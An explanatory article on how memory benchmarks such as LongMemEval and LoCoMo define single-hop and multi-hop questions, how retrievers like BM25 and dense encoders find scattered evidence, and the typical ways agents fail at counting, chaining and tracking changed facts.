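# Single-hop and multi-hop retrieval in long conversations: testing whether an agent can find and combine scattered evidence

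## What single-hop and multi-hop mean in a long conversation

In a test of conversational memory, an AI agent gets a long record of earlier chats and must answer a question about them. For a single-hop question, all the evidence is in one place in the record, usually one chat. For a multi-hop question, the evidence is in two or more places, and the agent has to find and combine all of it. *LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 500 questions for chat assistants, gives an example of each.

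The single-hop example is "How long is my commute to work?" It can be answered from a single earlier remark, in which the user mentioned listening to audiobooks on the daily commute, "which takes 45 minutes each way".

The multi-hop example is "How many musical instruments do I currently own?" The answer is four, which the agent has to work out from separate remarks. In one chat, the user wants a piano technician to service a Korg B1. In another, the user has been playing a black Fender Stratocaster a lot lately. In a third, the user mentions owning a Yamaha FG800 acoustic guitar for about eight years. Elsewhere, the user is thinking of selling an old Pearl Export drum set, which still counts because the sale hasn't happened. An agent that recalls only three of these four remarks will get the count wrong.

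### The parts of a conversation history

A turn is one message by one participant. A session is one dated sitting of conversation, made of many turns. The history is all the sessions the agent has seen before the question arrives. Wu and colleagues also use "round" for two turns, a user's message and the assistant's response.

Wu and colleagues write each test item as four parts, (S, q, t_q, a). S is the history, a sequence (t₁, S₁), (t₂, S₂), … (t_N, S_N) in which each session S_i has a timestamp t_i. The question is q, its date t_q falls after the last session, and a is the reference answer (or, for open-ended questions, a description of a good answer). The system under test receives the sessions one at a time and sees the question only at the end. So when the user mentions the Korg B1, the agent has to decide what to keep without knowing that a count of instruments will matter later.

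The evidence set is the turns or sessions that annotators marked as needed to answer the question. The commute question has one item in its evidence set, and the instruments question has four. For LongMemEval, human annotators broke each answer into separate evidence statements, and each statement went into its own session. Most of its questions need more than one session, and some need six.

All the remaining sessions in the history are distractor sessions, which hold nothing needed for the question. The four remarks about instruments total 48 words, while the shorter standard version of the benchmark has about 50 sessions per question, or roughly 115,000 tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes). The longer version has 500 sessions and about 1.5 million tokens.

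### Indexing, retrieval and reading

An agent can give a language model the whole history. Wu and colleagues consider this inefficient and cite earlier findings that models use information less well as the input grows. Most of the memory systems they survey search the history instead, and Wu and colleagues describe this process in three steps.

1. **Indexing** takes place as the history builds up. The system turns each session into one or more stored items, and each item has a key and a value. The key is what a later search will compare with the question, and the value is the text that the search will hand over. In the simplest design they are the same text. An item can be a whole session, a single round, or a short fact that a language model has drawn out of the session, such as "the user's commute takes 45 minutes each way". Short facts are compact, but any detail that the extraction left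 out is gone.
2. **Retrieval** starts when the question arrives. A component called the retriever forms a query, which is often just the question itself, ranks the stored items against it and passes on the k highest. These are the top-k passages.
3. **Reading** is the job of a language model, the reader, which gets the question and the top-k passages and writes the answer.

With k set to 5, the commute question needs one particular passage among the five retrieved, while the instruments question needs four. If each passage holds only one of the remarks, a full count is impossible when k is below 4. Even when all four passages are retrieved, the reader has to notice that the user still has the drum set, and then add up the instruments.

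The steps can run more than once. In MemWalker, one of the systems that Wu and colleagues survey, the reader moves through the stored material and can search again if what it has found is inadequate.

### Two ways to rank passages

Word-overlap search ranks passages by the words they share with the question, regardless of word order. The standard formula is BM25, which grew out of a search system at City University in London in the 1980s and 1990s. Each question word found in a passage raises its score, and each repeat of that word adds less than the one before. The formula also lowers the scores of long passages because they are more likely to contain question words by chance.

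Rare words also count for more than common ones. If a history has N passages and n of them contain a given word, the usual weight for that word is

ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5)).

In a history of 50 passages, a word that occurs in only one of them gets a weight of about 3.5, while a word that occurs in 40 gets about 0.2. In the commute question, then, a passage containing both words gets nearly all of its score from "commute" and very little from "my".

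Embedding search is meant to match texts by meaning. A trained neural network, the encoder, turns each text into a long list of numbers called a vector, so that texts with related meanings get vectors close together. *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of the question "Who is the bad guy in lord of the rings?" and a passage that answers it by describing an actor's role as "the villain Sauron". A word-matching system would struggle to connect the two, but a good encoder puts "bad guy" near "villain".

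Their system computes a vector of 768 numbers for every passage in advance. When a question comes in, the system computes a vector for it too and scores each passage by the dot product, multiplying the two vectors number by number and summing the results. The k highest-scoring passages go to the reader. In training, each question is paired with a right passage and several wrong ones, and the encoders that compute the vectors are adjusted until the right passage tends to score highest.

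How much embedding retrieval helps depends on how people phrase their questions. On a set of real Google queries, Karpukhin and colleagues found a passage with the answer among the top 20 for 78.4% of questions, compared with 59.1% for BM25. On SQuAD, where people wrote the questions while looking at the source paragraph, BM25 did better, at 68.8% to 63.2%. Karpukhin and colleagues attribute this partly to the questions reusing the paragraph's words. Users who ask about something they mentioned weeks ago don't have the old chat in front of them, so their questions are probably more like the Google queries. Consistent with this, Wu and colleagues found that both embedding retrievers they tested did much better than BM25 in most settings.

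Of the two opening examples, the commute question shares the word "commute" with the remark that answers it, but the instruments question shares no content word with any of its four remarks. A word-overlap search can find the sessions containing those remarks only if the user used some of the question's words elsewhere in them. An embedding search should place guitars and drum sets fairly near "musical instruments", but it will probably also place chats about concerts and music lessons there, and those compete for the same k places.

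In their basic form, both methods compare each passage only with the question, so they can miss a passage whose relevance becomes clear only after reading another one.

### Where "hop" comes from

The term "multi-hop" comes from question answering over documents. *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018), a dataset of about 113,000 questions on Wikipedia, defines multi-hop reasoning as reasoning with information from more than one document. In most earlier datasets, a single paragraph was enough to answer a question.

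Yang and colleagues collected their questions by following the hyperlinks in the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles. Crowd workers saw two linked paragraphs and wrote a question that needed both. One of the paper's examples is "when was the singer and songwriter of Radiohead born?" To answer it, someone has to work out that the singer is Thom Yorke and then look up his date of birth. Yang and colleagues call Thom Yorke the "bridge entity" because his name connects the two paragraphs.

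*Multi-Hop Paragraph Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Feldman and El-Yaniv, 2019) extended the idea from reasoning to search. In single-hop retrieval, as the paper defines it, the question alone can be enough to find the one paragraph that holds the evidence. In multi-hop retrieval, the answer requires at least two paragraphs, and a system often has to read one before it can recognise the other as relevant.

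Feldman and El-Yaniv give the example of a question about when the football manager who recruited David Beckham managed Manchester United. One paragraph, about the club's 1995–96 season, names Alex Ferguson as the manager who brought Beckham into the team. A second paragraph gives Ferguson's years at the club, 1986 to 2013, but doesn't mention Beckham. Based on the question alone, the second paragraph looks no more relevant than one about any other manager in the club's history. They therefore built a system that uses the paragraphs from a first search to rewrite the query vector, then searches again with the new vector.

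*MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021), a dataset of some 25,000 questions with two to four hops, uses a stricter definition. It treats a hop as one step of reasoning and requires each step to depend on the output of the steps that lead into it, which the paper calls connected reasoning. "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" has two hops, because one must identify Sam Nujoma before looking for his successor, Hifikepunye Pohamba.

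Trivedi and colleagues also explain why longer chains are harder. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and the steps are independent, it gets all k steps right with probability at most p^k. At p = 0.9, that limit is 81% for two hops and 66% for four. The bound holds only for a model that takes every step. Models could often answer HotpotQA questions by a shortcut, which was part of the motive for their work.

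HotpotQA also includes questions that don't form chains. Yang and colleagues deliberately added comparison questions, such as whether Michael Jordan or Kobe Bryant played for more NBA teams. These need two paragraphs, but the question names both players, so a system can look them up in either order or at the same time. *Single Sequence Prediction over Reasoning Graphs for Multi-hop QA* (2023) reports a split of 80% bridge questions and 20% comparison questions. The 80% figure overstates the share of chains. When Yang and colleagues sorted a sample of 100 questions by hand, 42 required finding a bridge entity first. In some of the others, the answer was whatever entity satisfied several conditions at once.

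The document literature already used "multi-hop" loosely, to mean that the evidence is in more than one place, and strictly, to mean that one piece of evidence leads to the next.

### What changed with LoCoMo

The distinction mattered little in earlier datasets of multi-session dialogue, because their conversations had at most about five short sessions. Their evaluations also measured how well a model wrote the next reply and did not directly test whether it could recall a particular fact.

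LoCoMo, a 2024 benchmark built on much longer conversations between two people, introduced questions with reference answers and adopted the labels "single-hop" and "multi-hop", in their loose sense, for two of its categories. *MemMark* (2026), a paper on watermarking agents' memories that uses LoCoMo as a test set, gives the rule in its current form: single-hop questions require evidence from one session, and multi-hop questions require combining evidence from several. The rule depends only on where the evidence is, not on whether one fact leads to another.

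The instruments question is multi-hop by this rule, although finding a remark about one instrument doesn't help an agent find the next. A question can also need linked steps and still be single-hop. Suppose a user mentions in one session that their dentist is Dr Okafor, and a few turns later that Dr Okafor's practice has moved to Mill Road. "Where is my dentist's practice?" takes two linked steps, which Trivedi and colleagues would count as two hops, but the session rule makes it single-hop because both facts are in one session.

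| Question | Evidence in more than one session | One fact leads to the next | Label by the session rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the commute | No | No | Single-hop |
| Number of instruments | Yes | No | Multi-hop |
| Dentist's practice, both facts in one session | No | Yes | Single-hop |
| Dentist's practice, facts in two sessions | Yes | Yes | Multi-hop |

The session rule works well for retrieval when the retriever stores whole sessions. The dentist question in the third row is then as simple as the commute question, because one successful search returns both facts. If the retriever stores single rounds instead, the two facts are stored separately, and the label no longer describes what the search has to do.

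The wording of the rule also varies between papers. In *ContextFact* (2026), single-hop questions in LoCoMo "target individual facts" and multi-hop questions combine several pieces of evidence. Neither description mentions sessions, so a question that needs several facts from the same session can be classified differently under this wording than under *MemMark*'s. For example, a LongMemEval question about the user's weekly hours in peak season needs one remark about a 40-hour average and another about 10 extra hours. The remarks are in separate sessions, so the question is multi-hop under either wording. If they were in the same session, it would be single-hop under *MemMark*'s wording but still multi-hop under *ContextFact*'s.

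Category names can also obscure which questions have scattered evidence. *MemMark* counts 841 single-hop and 282 multi-hop questions in LoCoMo, but also 321 "temporal" questions, and a question about which of two events came first may well draw on two sessions. LongMemEval doesn't use the word "hop" but has a "multi-session" category. According to *ContextFact*, that category has 133 of the 500 questions, yet most of the 500 need more than one session, because questions about dates and changed facts generally do too. Anyone who wants all the questions with scattered evidence has to sort them by evidence set rather than by category name.

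## What an agent must track when the evidence is scattered

The evidence set shows how many passages an agent has to find, but not whether the passages depend on one another or what the agent must do with them. A count, a two-step lookup and a question about a changed phone number may each have two evidence items, yet agents tend to get them wrong in different ways.

It helps to separate five kinds of question, which can overlap. Some questions require one fact from one place. Collecting questions require several independent facts, usually for a count or a list. In chain questions, the agent must find one fact before it can search for the next. Other questions concern something that has changed, so the agent must replace an old value with a new one. The fifth kind requires a judgement about a person that is not stated in any single turn.

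### One fact in one place

LoCoMo includes a question about when Melanie, one of the two speakers, read the book "Nothing is Impossible". *Choosing How to Remember* (2026), a paper on how agents should organise their memories, reproduces the evidence. In a session dated 12 July 2023, Melanie mentions "This book I read last year", so the answer is 2022.

Even here the agent has to track the speaker and the session date as well as the remark. It needs the speaker because Melanie's friend Caroline talks about reading in the next turn, and without the date it can't tell which year "last year" means. Two memory systems, MemoryOS and Mem0, replied that they had no record or evidence. One reason may be that Melanie shared a photo of the book's cover, and the photo's caption doesn't include the title.

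An agent can stop searching once it finds a passage that answers the question, provided the fact hasn't changed since. The agent can rarely tell from the question whether it has. For example, one passage is enough to answer "How long is my commute to work?" unless the user later changed jobs.

### Collecting questions fail by omission

LongMemEval includes the question "How many different types of citrus fruits have I used in my cocktail recipes?" *ETAMem* (2026) reports that its memory system, also called ETAMem, wrongly answered "2 (orange and lemon)". The system had retrieved three-quarters of the evidence but missed a chat about a Daiquiri with fresh lime juice.

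The passages about orange and lemon don't indicate that the history also mentions the lime. Each makes sense alone, so the agent doesn't notice that anything is missing. Its wrong answer looks right because it is a plausible number or a neat list that is too short. Checking the listed items against the history won't reveal the omission, since every one of them is there.

The agent has to keep a running list and know which mentions refer to the same thing. If the user describes one Daiquiri in two sessions, a count of cocktails should include it once. In its answering instructions, *Recall What Is Missing* (2026) tells the reader model to look for such duplicates. It also warns against the opposite error, which it calls the most common mistake, of finding relevant items and then dropping them by filtering too strictly. The reader model can therefore omit items even when the retriever has found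 them.

The agent must also decide what belongs on the list. *When Agent Memory Needs to Compute* (2026) tested a system that writes a small program to do the counting. For a question about which objects an agent had interacted with and how often, the program did the arithmetic correctly but counted visits to furniture as interactions, while the reference answer counted only objects picked up or moved. Generating more programs didn't help when the model made the same mistake each time.

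In a group conversation, the agent must also track who said what. *GroupMemBench* (2026), a benchmark of conversations with many participants, includes a question about a party named in one person's request. The memory system MemGPT retrieved messages by two other people on the same subject and listed all seven groups they had mentioned. The list was too long because it combined what several speakers had said.

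Knowing when to stop is harder for a collecting question than for a lookup, because the agent doesn't know the total in advance. If several differently worded searches find nothing new, the agent has reason to stop, though the list may still be incomplete. A fixed top-k sets the number of passages retrieved without regard to how many the question needs. In *Evaluating Memory Structure in LLM Agents* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro answered count-based questions about sets of transactions. With ten retrieved passages, its average score was 1.0 for 10 transactions, 0.2 for 20 and 0 for 50. With twenty passages, the score for 20 transactions rose to 0.73, but the other two did not change.

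### Chain questions fail by losing the link

Another LoCoMo question is "Where did Caroline move from 4 years ago?" The answer is Sweden, and the evidence is in two consecutive sessions. In the first, on 9 June 2023, Caroline says of her friends, "I've known these friends for 4 years, since I moved from my home country." In the second, she describes a necklace as "a gift from my grandma in my home country, Sweden".

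| Part of the question | Turn about the friends | Turn about the necklace |
|---|---|---|
| Caroline | Speaker | Speaker |
| move | "moved" | No match |
| from | "from" | "from" |
| 4 years | "4 years" | No match |

An agent that answers correctly could proceed like this:

1. It searches with the question. The turn about the friends ranks high because of "moved" and "4 years". The turn about the necklace shares only "from" and the speaker's name, which many other turns share too.
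2. It reads the turn about the friends and works out what is missing. It now has the event and the time, but the place is only "my home country". "My" means Caroline's, because she is speaking.
3. It searches for "Caroline's home country". This query matches the turn about the necklace, through words that were not in the original question.
4. It joins the two turns. Both are Caroline's and both refer to her home country, so she moved from Sweden. Neither turn states this outright.

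Embedding search may also fail at the first step. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) use this question as a case study in *E-mem*. They explain that the vector for the second turn mostly reflects the necklace and the gift, so it is too far from a question about moving to make the top k. Researchers have also measured this lack of shared words across whole benchmarks.

Unlike wrong answers to collecting questions, these wrong answers often show that a fact is missing. In the case study by Wang and colleagues, the ordinary retrieval system answered that Caroline had moved from her home country but that the history didn't mention which one. In *Choosing How to Remember*, MemoryOS answered "Unknown" and Mem0 "No information available". *MemTrace* (2026), a study of errors in memory systems, describes the same pattern more generally, with the retriever returning a memory of the main event without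 the adjacent fact needed to complete the answer. A tester who sees "not mentioned" should therefore check the evidence set before crediting the agent with admitting ignorance.

During the search, the agent must keep track of the unresolved link ("which country is her home country?") and the person it belongs to. It can stop when the last fact found is of the type the question calls for, though deciding this takes some judgement. In an example from *MemCoT* (Lei, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the system found Sweden and then looked for the city where the grandmother lives. It found nothing more and answered "Sweden", which was enough.

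Papers label this question differently. Wang and colleagues call it multi-hop, in line with the session rule, but *Memory Echo in Single-Agent Long-Term Memory* (2026) lists it as single-hop. Before comparing category scores from two papers, a tester should check that the categories contain the same questions.

### Questions about something that changed fail by staleness

In one *MemTrace* case, an older memory put a user's running total of bird species at 27, and a later one put it at 32. The retriever returned the older memory and a related one about a Northern Flicker, but not the later total. A reader given only those passages cannot tell that 27 is outdated.

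A stale answer is hard to spot because it was once correct. It has the right form, and a real turn in the history supports it. Catching it requires looking for a later turn that replaces the earlier one.

The agent must keep the date of each value and know how a later remark changes it. "I'm up to 32 species" replaces an earlier count of 27, whereas "I saw three new species today" adds to it. The agent can stop at the first good match for a fact that doesn't change, but for a value that does, it must also look for later mentions, which may be worded differently.

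Retrieving the new value is not enough, because an agent can have the relevant fact in front of it and still act on an outdated or incomplete version. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls this "state drift." In one form, the agent follows an earlier, more emphatic commitment instead of a later change. In another, nothing has changed, but the agent uses a competing value because it comes up more often.

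A third form involves values that depend on other values. To adapt an example from Fan and colleagues, suppose a team says it needs five outside annotators because it has 1,600 items to label. If the number of items later falls to 1,200, the figure of five is out of date, even though nobody has revised it. The agent has to remember that the figure was based on the number of items. The MEME benchmark has tasks built around such dependencies.

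The agent can also make the opposite error and discard a value that still holds. Fan and colleagues include scenarios to catch this, because otherwise an agent that always preferred the latest mention would do well for the wrong reason.

In a test of whether drift survives perfect retrieval, DeepSeek-V4-Flash received only the annotated evidence for 306 LongMemEval questions that span sessions. It got 36 wrong, and judges from two model families both attributed 16 of those to drift. Human annotators attributed fewer failures to drift than the model judges did, so 16 is best read as an upper estimate.

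The drift accounted for 10 of 14 failures on multi-session questions but only 2 of 8 on knowledge-update questions, the opposite of what one would expect from the category names. These numbers are small, but the pattern makes sense because a question that asks the agent to collect items can also require the current status of each one. In the instruments question, for example, the drum set counts only if the user still owns it.

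*STALE* (2026), a benchmark of 400 scenarios in which a later remark implicitly overturns an earlier one, found that models can recognise a memory as outdated and still fail to apply the update. They were especially likely to make this mistake when a question was worded as if the old state still held. For instance, if a user who has left a job in Leeds asks which train to catch for the Leeds office, a model making this mistake would give a train time. Changes that affected other facts were also especially hard.

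### Judgements fail by overreach or refusal

Suppose a user asks for a quieter restaurant in one session, mentions in another that they left a colleague's party early, and turns down a group tour in a third. Later the user's partner asks whether a surprise party would be a good idea. The user never says they dislike crowds, but together the three remarks suggest that a large party would be a mistake.

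The agent has to track who each of these episodes is about and when it happened. A friend leaving a party early would not be evidence about the user, and three remarks from one exhausting month would be weaker evidence than three spread over a year. The agent also has to look for counterexamples, such as a festival the user loved.

An agent can answer wrongly by treating a single episode as a fixed trait, or by refusing to answer because the user never stated a view. For questions about whether someone has a given trait, *Recall What Is Missing* instructs the reader to weigh indirect evidence too and to answer "somewhat" when there is some evidence but it isn't strong. It also forbids answering "not mentioned" when any memory holds relevant information. This should reduce refusals, but it could cause wrong answers on LoCoMo's adversarial questions, where the agent should recognise that the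 question has no answer.

An agent can sensibly stop searching when further evidence no longer changes its judgement, rather than after a set number of episodes. Lei and colleagues report that on LoCoMo, their system with GPT-4o-mini, an older model, took an average of 1.52 rounds on single-hop questions and 1.83 on multi-hop ones before it rated the evidence sufficient. It took 3.25 on "open-domain" questions, which combine facts about a speaker with common sense or world knowledge. Not all of these questions call for a judgement of character, but no turn in the conversation states their answers either.

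### Several evidence items or an evidence chain

Lei and colleagues express the difference between collecting and chain questions in terms of probability. Given a question Q, the aim is to maximize P(A, E | Q), the probability of getting both the answer A and the evidence E = {e₁, …, eₙ}.

If the evidence items are independent, the agent can split Q into sub-queries q₁ to qₙ, each with its own part of the answer, a₁ to aₙ. Then

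P(A, E | Q) = [P(a₁ | e₁, q₁) × … × P(aₙ | eₙ, qₙ)] × [P(e₁ | q₁) × … × P(eₙ | qₙ)].

The first bracket covers the reader's work and the second covers the retriever's. No search depends on another's result, so the agent can run them in any order. The difficulty is that there may be too many items to fit in the top k, as with the instruments question.

In a chain, each search depends on what the agent has already found:

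P(A, E | Q) = P(A | eₙ, …, e₁, Q) × P(e₁ | Q) × P(e₂ | e₁, Q) × … × P(eₙ | eₙ₋₁, …, e₁, Q).

For the question about Sweden, e₁ is the turn about the friends and e₂ is the turn about the necklace. Suppose, using invented figures, that the agent finds e₁ with probability 0.9. It finds e₂ with probability 0.1 from the question alone, but with probability 0.8 after reading e₁. If the two finds are otherwise independent, a single search with the original question finds both turns about 9% of the time, while a two-step search finds both 72% of the time.

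The independence assumption holds best when the question names its parts. Lei and colleagues give the example of asking what John did in England and Japan, which splits into two searches. The citrus question doesn't name any fruit, so the agent can't know how many sub-queries to write. It could try every citrus fruit it can think of, but that would use knowledge from outside the question.

They call the independent case "single-hop" even when it has many evidence items, and use "multi-hop" only for chains. LoCoMo's categories follow the session rule instead, so their LoCoMo scores for the two categories don't measure the difference between their two formulas.

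### When one query is enough

Hu, Wang and McAuley (2026), in *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions*, draw the line elsewhere. Their benchmark, MemoryAgentBench, tests four abilities:

- **Accurate retrieval** is finding the right passages in the history. It covers both one-hop and multi-hop questions, as long as a single query can reach the information.
- **Test-time learning** is picking up a new task from examples in the conversation.
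- **Long-range understanding** is forming a view of the whole history, as in summarising a novel.
- **Selective forgetting** is replacing outdated facts when newer ones contradict them.

They regard most LongMemEval tasks, including multi-session ones, as single-retrieval problems. Applied to the examples above, the three ways of sorting give different labels.

| Question | Session rule | Lei and colleagues | Hu and colleagues |
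|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the commute | Single-hop | Single-hop | Accurate retrieval |
| Number of citrus fruits | Multi-hop | Single-hop | Accurate retrieval, if one query reaches all the items |
| Country that Caroline left | Multi-hop | Multi-hop | Accurate retrieval, if one query reaches both turns |
| Number of bird species | Multi-hop, if the evidence set includes both totals from separate sessions | No separate class | Selective forgetting |
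| Surprise party | Multi-hop | No separate class | Long-range understanding, if it takes a view of the whole history |

Hu and colleagues' approach usefully separates questions that search can help answer from those for which selecting passages is the wrong method. Their results partly support this distinction. Adding BM25 search to GPT-4o-mini raised its average score for accurate retrieval from 49.2 to 60.5 but lowered its average score for long-range understanding from 46.2 to 35.6.

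The gain in retrieval came partly from the set-up, however. The retrieval histories averaged between 197,000 and 534,000 tokens, and GPT-4o-mini could hold only 128,000, so without search it lost the oldest text. GPT-4.1-mini, which can hold a million tokens, scored 71.8 on retrieval without search.

There are also good reasons to treat overwriting as a separate ability. Hu and colleagues point out that a collecting question requires the agent to keep every relevant item, while an update requires it to set one aside. But the agent shouldn't necessarily delete the old value. PersonaMem, a benchmark of changing user preferences, includes questions about how a preference developed and why it changed, which require the earlier values.

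A single question can also involve both demands. MemoryAgentBench includes multi-hop questions, such as where a person's spouse died, about facts that later statements contradict. GPT-5-mini scored highest on these, at 28%, but scored 78% on the corresponding single-hop questions. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so the size of the gap may have changed.

The single-query test is weak because its result depends on the system as much as on the question. One query might return both of Caroline's turns if k is large enough, but it won't if k is small. A low score for accurate retrieval also doesn't show whether the evidence didn't fit in the top k or the agent never learned what to search for next.

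The split by Lei and colleagues is more useful for that diagnosis because the two failures need different remedies. *MemRetriever* (Jiang, Li and Li, 2026) builds a similar distinction into its search agent, which can send several queries at once when a question has many sides, or a single precise query when it has identified which fact is missing. The categories in MemoryAgentBench are the better guide for deciding whether to rely on search at all.

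### Why a change of topic matters apart from distance

Pieces of evidence that are far apart in a history are often also about different topics, but distance and topic changes cause different problems. Distance affects any system that favours recent sessions, and it affects a model that reads the whole history because more text lies between the facts. It matters much less for a retriever that only compares each passage with the question. A change of topic affects that comparison directly, even between neighbouring turns.

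The wording of scattered evidence is the first thing to change. Caroline's two turns are in consecutive sessions, but one comes from a conversation about friends and the other from a conversation about jewellery.

Jiang and colleagues note that the same entity may also go by different descriptions in different conversations. A user might say "my dentist" when planning the week and "Dr Okafor" when complaining about a bill. An agent that doesn't connect the two will fail to follow a chain of evidence that depends on that link, or may count the same person twice.

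Many memory systems also group what they store, and a passing remark can end up in the wrong group. In a long LoCoMo conversation about pets, Caroline says "I used to go horseback riding with my dad when I was a kid". The matching question is what activity she used to do with her dad. Answering it takes only this one turn, and the question shares several words with it, yet *Choosing How to Remember* reports that MemoryOS answered "drawing flowers" and Mem0 had no information. The systems probably stored the conversation as one about pets and lost the aside about her father.

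A retriever can come close to the right passage and still miss it. Lei and colleagues examined failed searches on LoCoMo by LightRAG, a graph-based retriever, with the history cut into chunks of about 200 tokens. They report that more than a third of the wrongly retrieved chunks were within ten chunks of the right one. A tester who wants to know why an agent missed something should therefore record topic and distance separately for each evidence item. The benchmark EngramaBench makes this easier because its topic areas are labelled.

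## Questions about one continuing conversation: LoCoMo and REALTALK

Several of the examples so far, including Caroline's move from Sweden and the book Melanie read, come from LoCoMo. Each of its ten histories is one long conversation between two people, with about 200 questions on it. Maharana, Lee and colleagues made the conversations with language models and human editors (*Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents*, 2024). REALTALK, released in 2025, follows a similar plan but uses messages that real people sent each other.

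### Building LoCoMo

Maharana and colleagues worked in five steps:

1. They took a short description of each speaker, four or five sentences long, from an older dialogue dataset. GPT-3.5-turbo expanded it into a fuller persona, with details such as age, job, family and daily habits.
2. Another OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, wrote up to 25 dated events for each speaker, covering 6 to 12 months. It began with three independent events, then added batches of three that followed from earlier ones. The result is an event graph, whose links show which event caused which. In one graph, Jack wants to be a hotel manager, enrols in a hotel management course in July, and posts about it excitedly three months later.
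3. Two agents running on GPT-3.5-turbo played the speakers and wrote the conversation session by session. After each session, the model wrote a summary of the conversation so far and a set of "observations", which are short factual statements such as "Melanie is busy with kids and work." For the next session, each agent received the latest summary, relevant observations, its persona, and the events dated between the previous session and the new one.
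4. Human annotators edited nearly 15% of the turns. They corrected contradictions between sessions and deleted events from the graph if the speakers never mentioned them.
5. Finally, the team added questions, each with a reference answer and the ID numbers of the turns that contain the evidence. Where possible, the answers reuse the conversation's own wording.

The third step largely determines which sessions contain the evidence. An agent learns of an event only after its date, so the event tends to come up in the next session. Its consequences have later dates and tend to come up in later sessions. A question that connects an event with its consequences will therefore often need evidence from more than one session.

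The agents also shared photos, about 91 per conversation. An agent wrote a caption for the photo it wanted, and a web search found a matching image. For the question-answering tests, Maharana and colleagues replaced each image with an automatic caption. These captions can omit text that appears only in the photo, as may have happened with the title of Melanie's book.

A typical record in the released data has the question "When did Caroline go to the LGBTQ support group?" and the answer "7 May 2023". Its only evidence is the third turn of the first session, where Caroline says she went "yesterday". The session is dated 8 May.

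### Categories and counts

Maharana and colleagues separate single-hop from multi-hop questions by whether the evidence is in one session or several. They define the other three categories by the kind of reasoning required, regardless of where the evidence is. For example, the support-group question is "temporal" even though all its evidence is in one turn.

| Category | Code in the data file | Questions | What the agent has to do |
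|---|---|---|---|
| Single-hop | 4 | 841 | Find the answer in one session |
| Multi-hop | 1 | 282 | Combine information from several sessions |
| Temporal | 2 | 321 | Work out dates, durations or the order of events |
| Open-domain | 3 | 96 | Combine what a speaker said with outside knowledge |
| Adversarial | 5 | 446 | Recognise that the question has no answer |

The codes are easy to misread because the paper lists the categories in a different order, starting with single-hop. *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* (2026) gives the correct key. Anyone who assumes that code 1 means single-hop will report results under the wrong names. *Compaction, decay and reinforcement in a two-tier conversational memory* (2026) reports 96 "multi-hop" questions, which is the number of questions in the open-domain category.

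The five categories contain 1,986 questions, but many recent papers report results on only 1,540 of them. *LycheeMemory V2* (2026), for example, leaves out the adversarial questions because they aren't part of the standard comparison. Of the remaining questions, 55% are single-hop and 18% are multi-hop, so a system that improves by 10 points on multi-hop questions alone gains less than 2 points overall.

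Including adversarial questions in the average can make an agent that can't see the evidence and often declines to answer look better than one that remembers a little more. In the 2024 tests, Llama-3-70B could read only about the last 4,000 tokens of a conversation. It scored 17.0 on both single-hop and multi-hop questions but 80.0 on adversarial ones, for an overall score of 30.1. Llama-2-70B, with the same limit, did slightly better on single-hop and multi-hop questions but scored only 18.4 overall, because it scored 15.7 on the adversarial ones. Leaving these questions out entirely would remove the check on agents that invent answers, so it makes sense to report them separately.

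### The 2024 results

Maharana and colleagues marked answers by F1, which measures how many words an answer shares with the reference. Precision P is the share of the answer's words that are in the reference, recall R is the share of the reference's words that are in the answer, and

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

If the reference is "Sweden" and the agent answers "She moved from Sweden", then P is 1/4, R is 1 and F1 is 0.4, although the answer is correct. F1 can also be lenient. If the reference lists four one-word hobbies and the agent names three, P is 1, R is 3/4 and F1 is about 0.86. A judge model that accepts only complete lists would give that answer no credit.

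The paper has two versions with different data. The first, from early 2024, used 50 conversations. The second, published that August at ACL, a computational linguistics conference, kept only the longest, as project collaborator adymaharana explained on GitHub. The remaining ten average 588 turns, 27 sessions and 16,618 tokens.

| Measure | First version: single-hop | First version: multi-hop | ACL version: single-hop | ACL version: multi-hop |
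|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans, F1 | 95.1 | 85.8 | 95.1 | 85.8 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo with a 16K window, F1 | 56.4 | 42.0 | 52.6 | 36.7 |
| Evidence recall (%), 5 retrieved turns | 66.2 | 34.4 | 68.0 | 35.4 |
| Evidence recall (%), 50 retrieved turns | 90.4 | 75.5 | 91.1 | 73.0 |

The human scores are identical in both versions even though the questions changed, so the team probably carried them over from the first version. Comparisons between humans and models on the ten released conversations are therefore approximate. GPT-3.5-turbo's scores may have dropped partly because of length, since the average conversation in the ACL version no longer quite fits in a 16K window.

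GPT-4-turbo, the best model in the ACL version, scored 72.3 on single-hop questions and 51.5 on multi-hop ones, a gap of 20.8 points. Humans also scored 9.3 points lower on multi-hop questions, so some of the model's gap probably reflects harder questions or stricter scoring of longer answers rather than a failure of memory.

The gap between single-hop and multi-hop scores can also be small because a model does poorly on both. With a 4K window, GPT-3.5-turbo scored 23.8 on single-hop questions and 18.0 on multi-hop ones, a difference of 5.8 points. With a 16K window, both scores rose, but the difference grew to 15.9 points. The gap is therefore hard to interpret without the two scores.

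The retrieval tests used the embedding retriever DRAGON, with GPT-3.5-turbo as the reader. Increasing the number of retrieved turns from 5 to 50 raised evidence recall on multi-hop questions from 35.4% to 73.0%, but raised F1 only from 31.2 to 40.6, so both the retriever and the reader limited performance. Retrieving 50 turns still gave better multi-hop answers than filling the 16K window with as much of the conversation as would fit, which scored 36.7.

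### Why session summaries gave poor answers

Maharana and colleagues also tried storing the summaries and observations from the third step in place of the turns themselves. The summaries did well on recall and badly on answers. In the ACL version, ten summaries come to about 1,300 tokens and fifty turns to about 1,500, so it is fair to compare them:

| Retrieved text | Recall (%), single-hop | Recall (%), multi-hop | F1, single-hop | F1, multi-hop |
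|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 turns | 91.1 | 73.0 | 60.1 | 40.6 |
| 10 session summaries | 88.7 | 72.7 | 36.0 | 29.9 |

Recall is nearly the same in the two rows, but it measures different things. For turns, it measures how often the retriever finds the turn with the evidence. For summaries, it measures how often the retriever finds the summary of the right session, even if the summary leaves out the evidence. Finding the right summary is also easier, since ten summaries chosen at random would cover more than a third of a 27-session conversation.

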